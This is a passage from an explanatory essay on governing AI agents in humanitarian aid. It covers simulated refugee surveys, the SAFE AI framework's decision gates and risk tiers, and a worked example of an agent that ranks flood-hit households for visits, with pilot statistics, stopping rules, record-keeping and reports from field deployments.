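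The content of the mistakes is more worrying than their number. Two were about schooling. In the survey, 77% of the women had received no education, but the program answered that it had been to school. It also answered that its children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, although 54% of households reported that theirs had not. An agency that relied on these answers might print leaflets that most of the women can't read.

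A correct answer can also mislead. If the program's answer to the question about children's schooling had been "no", it would have matched 54% of households and misrepresented the other 46%. Anyone planning classes needs to know about both groups, but one imaginary woman's answer can describe only one of them.

Albrecht calls the test preliminary and wants such programs to supplement surveys, although the paper allows using them alone where a survey is impossible. In *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025), Albrecht reports that aid workers and mediators at a workshop had deeper doubts. Some pointed out that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Albrecht proposes giving refugee-led organisations from Darfur the authority to approve or change the character. This would be a real safeguard if they could also shut it down, but they still could not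 check every answer it gave to a donor.

Some UN agencies are now testing the idea more rigorously. *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?*, by MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues, describes SimulacraBench, a competition that opened in August 2026. Teams submit programs that try to predict unpublished answers from four survey programmes in 15 countries. The organisers run the programs, so the teams never see anyone's answers, and programs score better if they report their uncertainty accurately. This is a much harder test than Amina's, because a program has to capture how people differ.

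Other work suggests that simulated answers are unsafe on their own. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2026) examined two surveys on nutrition, politics and economics and found that simulated answers introduced a bias of 24% to 86%. Correcting them with real people's answers reduced the bias to below 5%, and using both together was equivalent to having up to 14% more respondents. At best, an agency that had interviewed 100 refugees would know about as much as if it had interviewed 114. That could be useful where interviews are dangerous, but the agency would still have to find and interview the first 100 people, who could refuse to answer or ask what the questions were for.

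## How should an organisation decide whether to use such an agent?

An organisation should decide early whether to use an agent, while it can still withdraw at little cost. Once it has signed a contract and trained its staff, the people affected by the agent have little chance of stopping it. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this decision, called the SAFE AI framework. CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, produced it with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory, and the British government funded it. A revised version replaced the May 2026 original in August, and CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page describes the same stages and tiers.

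### How the framework works

The framework divides a project into four stages: defining the problem, designing the system, developing it, and using and monitoring it. Each stage has a "decision gate", where the organisation decides whether to continue, redesign, pause or stop. At the first gate, staff must be able to describe the problem without mentioning AI. The second gate tests the design and its safeguards, and the third tests the finished system. At the last gate, the organisation keeps revisiting its decision for as long as the system is in use. The people who build the system are not allowed to be the ones who approve it.

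The amount of checking depends on the tier.

| Tier | What the system does | Typical time to complete the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives staff internal advice that they can easily reverse | 1 to 2 days |
| 2 | Influences priorities or operations, with people overseeing it | 1 to 2 weeks |
| 3 | Directly affects people's access to aid, protection or information | Varies, and continues during use |

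An organisation that is unsure of the tier should choose the higher one.

Before launch, the organisation names a senior person who can pause, change or withdraw the system. It also publishes a Transparency Card, which records the system's purpose, data, risks and test results and names the person accountable. McElhinney and colleagues want the card to be simple enough for a field worker to share during a routine conversation. Before launch, systems in Tiers 2 and 3 also need an incident plan that covers who reports harm, what triggers a pause, and how the organisation will inform and support the people affected.

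### Which households to visit after a flood

Suppose an aid organisation works in a river district of 4,000 households. After a flood, 600 of them urgently need help because someone is injured, has lost essential medicine or has no clean water. The organisation has ten teams that can each visit 20 households a day, so they can reach 400 in the first two days. It wants an agent to combine satellite images, registration data and phone messages, propose which households to visit first, and update that order each evening using the teams' reports.

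The agent appears to belong in Tier 2 of *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) if supervisors review each evening's list. Tier 3 includes systems whose output staff may use without human oversight, so the agent would move up a tier if supervisors stopped reviewing the list.

Supervisors may stop checking the agent's lists without anyone deciding that they should. On the first night, a supervisor might spend an hour on the 200 names for the next day. By the fourth night, they are exhausted and spend ten minutes, and by the sixth they forward the list unchecked. The framework tells organisations to reassess the tier when they automate a system's output, but here the software hasn't changed. To detect the problem, the organisation could add two households that teams have already visited to each list and see whether the supervisor removes them. Supervisors should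 know about the test in advance so that they don't see it as a trap.

The organisation has good reason to choose Tier 3 from the start, because a household's position on the list affects how soon it gets help, and a mistake could lead to a death. Tier 3 also requires the organisation to design the system with the affected communities, and to abandon it if those communities can't have real influence. Designing it together is hardly possible in the hours after a flood, so this has to happen before the rainy season. For example, residents could help decide what counts as urgent.

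McElhinney and colleagues also tell organisations not to proceed if a system would greatly affect people who can't opt out and there is no way to fix this. Taken literally, that could rule out almost any agent that allocates emergency aid. The organisation could reduce the problem by reserving some visits each day for households that ask for one, or whose neighbours ask on their behalf, so that a low rank from the agent might delay a visit but could not prevent it.

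### The right comparison

The organisation now sends teams wherever village leaders ask for them. It could instead use a simple rule, visiting the lowest ground first and starting with households that include someone old or disabled. It could also spend the agent's budget on two more teams. Suppose the true results would be as follows.

| Method | Visits in two days | Urgent households found |
|---|---|---|
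| Village leaders' requests | 400 | 120 |
| Simple rule | 400 | 168 |
| Agent | 400 | 180 |
| Simple rule with two more teams | 480 | 192 |

On these figures, the organisation should use the simple rule and hire two more teams. The agent finds 50% more urgent households than current practice, but the rule alone achieves most of that improvement, and with the extra teams it finds more than the agent does. The rule is also easier to explain to a family that is still waiting.

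McElhinney and colleagues ask whether a solution without AI would be faster, cheaper or more accountable, and they warn that the cost of AI is often highest at the start. The budget for the agent should cover the software, training, monitoring and work with residents. Otherwise the organisation will underestimate how many extra staff it could hire for the same money.

The agent might still be the best choice if trained workers are impossible to find at short notice, or if satellite images show a broken embankment that the rule would miss. The organisation can safely compare the agent with the rule by applying both to records from the last flood, although those records cover only the households that teams reached.

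### What a small pilot can show

If the agent still looks promising, the next step in the framework is a small pilot before full use. Suppose the organisation randomly assigns 200 visits, half to the agent's list and half to the simple rule's. Field teams find 45 urgent households using the agent's list and 42 using the rule's, a difference of three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 points in the rule's favour to 17 in the agent's, so the pilot can't show which method is better. To detect a true difference of three points reliably, the organisation would need roughly 4,300 visits for each method, more than the number of households in the district.

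A small pilot is much better at finding practical failures than rare ones. It can show that addresses are wrong, that the list arrives after the teams have left, or that supervisors can't understand it. But if 100 checks find no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 120 households across the district.

The next flood may differ from earlier ones. Utkar reports that the confidence of a flood model in Bangladesh fell when extreme weather departed from past patterns. McElhinney and colleagues note that AI systems can perform worse in ordinary use at scale than in controlled tests.

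The pilot also has to examine households that the agent ranked low. In the example, 420 of the 3,600 households still unvisited after two days, or about 12%, urgently need help. When teams reach these households, they can ask when the problem began and compare the answers with the agent's ranking.

Where those households live matters as much as how many there are. If the rate is 30% in a village with poor phone coverage, the agent may be treating a lack of messages as a sign of safety. Utkar describes this problem in forecasts that combined data on conflict, displacement and food. Some of the most vulnerable areas had the weakest data, which sometimes made their risk appear lower than it was. Analysts learned to flag such areas for closer review.

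An agent that reads messages may also misjudge people who do get through. Vinck and Pham (2026) report in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* that, in their continuing tests, language models handle plainly stated needs, such as hunger or shelter, reasonably well, but do less well when fear, stigma or culture affects how people describe a problem. The agent might therefore recognise "there is water in our house" but miss a woman's hint that she is unsafe in the shelter.

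### When to stop, and who can do it

The framework requires the organisation to record what counts as acceptable performance before launch, but leaves it to choose the numbers. For the flood agent, it could agree to stop or pause if any of these happened:

- After two floods, the agent has not clearly found more urgent households than the simple rule.
- In any village, low-ranked households urgently need help at twice the average rate for low-ranked households across the district.
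- Supervisors miss more than a fifth of the test names on their lists.
- Requests for a visit go unanswered for more than a day.

The village result should trigger an immediate pause because it means the agent may be sending teams away from people in danger. Weak evidence of benefit is less urgent but still a reason to end the project. Without a rule agreed beforehand, staff who have spent a year on the agent will be tempted to ask to continue for another season.

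The named senior owner has authority to stop the system. For Tier 3, the framework says communities should also be able to require a pause or a permanent stop. The field supervisor should have the power to suspend the list for a day, because the owner may be in the capital and hard to reach after a flood. The owner could then decide whether it is safe to resume.

None of them can easily stop the agent unless the teams have something else to work from, so the organisation should keep a printed list based on the simple rule.

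The supplier may also change the system without asking. At a panel reported in CDAC Network's *Governance, procurement and the frontline*, Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now described a helpline chatbot that followed fixed rules until a routine update turned it into an AI system. The organisation had to close the service. McElhinney and colleagues recommend contracts that require notice of changes, allow the organisation to delay updates, and give it the right to audit the system. The organisation has the most power to obtain these terms before it signs.

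### Records that make harm traceable

To investigate harm later, the organisation needs to know what the agent recommended, what the worker did and why, and what happened. A record for one household might look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Ranked 2,950th of 4,000, with no phone messages from the household |
| Worker's action | Visited on the second day anyway |
| Reason | A neighbour said the man there had lost his insulin |
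| Outcome | The team found him ill and took him to a clinic |

The recommendation should include the time, the software version and the data the agent had, because a later version might rank the man differently. The organisation should also record the reason for the visit and its outcome. Otherwise, the visit would look like an unexplained departure from the plan, and nobody would learn that the worker was right.

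Suppose instead that nobody visited and the man died on the fourth day. Investigators reading the record would look at the missing phone data. If the agent had ranked him 50th and the team had been unable to cross a bridge, investigators would look at transport instead. They can tell these two cases apart only if the organisation keeps the whole list, including the households that nobody visited.

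Keeping records takes time from visits. If a team visits 20 households in an eight-hour day, two minutes of typing per household would take 40 minutes, or nearly two visits. The software can save its own recommendations, and workers could tick boxes for the action and outcome. They would need to write a reason only when they depart from the list and in a small random sample of other cases. The organisation should also limit access to the records and set a date for deleting them.

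McElhinney and colleagues warn that a long period with no recorded incidents is not evidence of safety, since harm may simply go unreported.

### What organisations report from the field

Most accounts of recent deployments come from the organisations that built or ran the systems, so they are better evidence of practical problems than of success. The International Rescue Committee tested AI in Signpost, its online information service for people in crises. Early versions met its quality standards about 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%, but staff had to review answers before sending them.

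On these figures, a worker who used to send ten answers an hour and now handles 17 still has to catch about four drafts an hour that are below standard. The organisation doesn't say how it measured productivity or how many bad drafts reviewers caught. It has since built agents with narrower roles and more safety checks, and piloted them in eight countries.

The International Rescue Committee's chatbot for teachers in north-east Nigeria grew from about 400 users to 4,700. This growth is good evidence that teachers can use the chatbot on the phones they already own, but not that pupils learn more. The organisation says "the jury is still out" on whether its current programmes will have the impact it hopes for.

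Disaster teams report a similar need for checking. According to Utkar, the flood warnings in Bangladesh sometimes brought planning discussions forward by several days, which could give teams time to move supplies. But people still had to interpret the warnings using local knowledge of the rivers. In Australia, wildfire detection produced false alarms that teams had to check on the ground, and responders came to trust it only over several fire seasons. Programs that assess damage from satellite images can mistake shadows or debris for ruined buildings. The flood organisation should therefore expect its teams to spend some time checking the agent, even if it works well.

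Coppi told the Geneva panel that humanitarian AI has already caused harm and that the sector is "very bad at tracking" it. CDAC Network adds that organisations rarely document failed pilots, so others repeat their mistakes. Published accounts therefore probably make these systems look more successful than they are.

### Voluntary rules and shrinking budgets

The framework has no legal force, so an organisation can ignore it or follow only the convenient parts. For now, the organisation also judges its own compliance. McElhinney and colleagues plan an independent audit service for a second phase, but in late November 2026 CDAC Network still described independent assurance as the next step. The flood organisation could publish a perfect Transparency Card even if its supervisors forwarded the list without reading it.

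McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that internal processes can't verify themselves. They argue that organisations need common standards and records before an outside auditor has anything to inspect, and that published cards let donors and communities compare systems in the meantime. This order is reasonable, but it doesn't protect people before the audit service exists. Until then, the flood organisation could ask a university or another aid agency to check a sample of its records.

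Comparison between organisations also matters because different agents can make the same mistake. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that individual agencies' policies cannot solve the problem alone. For example, if two agencies use different agents that rely on the same satellite images, both agents may wrongly rank the same village low, and staff may think the second list confirms the first.

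Vinck and Pham are concerned with who holds power over these systems. They argue that an AI system whose output determines access to aid should not go ahead unless people can appeal and staff can reverse the decision. Asking residents for information isn't enough if outsiders still choose the model, decide which risks are acceptable and control the contract. The SAFE AI framework partly meets this demand by giving communities the power to stop Tier 3 systems. But a community that depends on an organisation for food may hesitate to use that power against it, and no outside body yet makes the organisation comply.

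Budget cuts make all of this harder. In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, Vinck and Pham (2026) call AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity" because it promises to help a shrinking workforce meet growing needs. They warn that under such pressure, getting help with a decision can quickly turn into handing it over. They don't want aid workers to give up AI, and are adding it to KoboToolbox, the data collection platform they co-founded. They object to telling overstretched teams to refuse useful tools without offering them a safer alternative.

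Many aid workers already use AI without much guidance. *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* (Parkinson, 2026) reports a January survey in which 75% of respondents used AI daily or weekly, but only 23% worked for an organisation with a formal AI policy. The share with a policy was 39% in UN agencies and 13% in local organisations. People who answer a survey about AI may be more interested in it than most, so actual use could be lower. Still, local organisations, which are closest to the people affected, seem least prepared to check an agent.

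McElhinney and colleagues think an organisation has a reason to refuse AI if cost pressure is its main motive and there is no clear evidence of better results for people. They try to keep their framework manageable by matching the work to the risk and using committees that organisations already have. They also want donors to make the framework a condition of funding, including in the pooled funds that often reach local groups and currently carry no AI conditions.

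Donor conditions would make the framework somewhat more binding. But donors also help push organisations towards AI through their funding cuts and expectations. A donor that demands tests and records should therefore pay for the staff time they require. Otherwise, a small local organisation may have to take that time from household visits.
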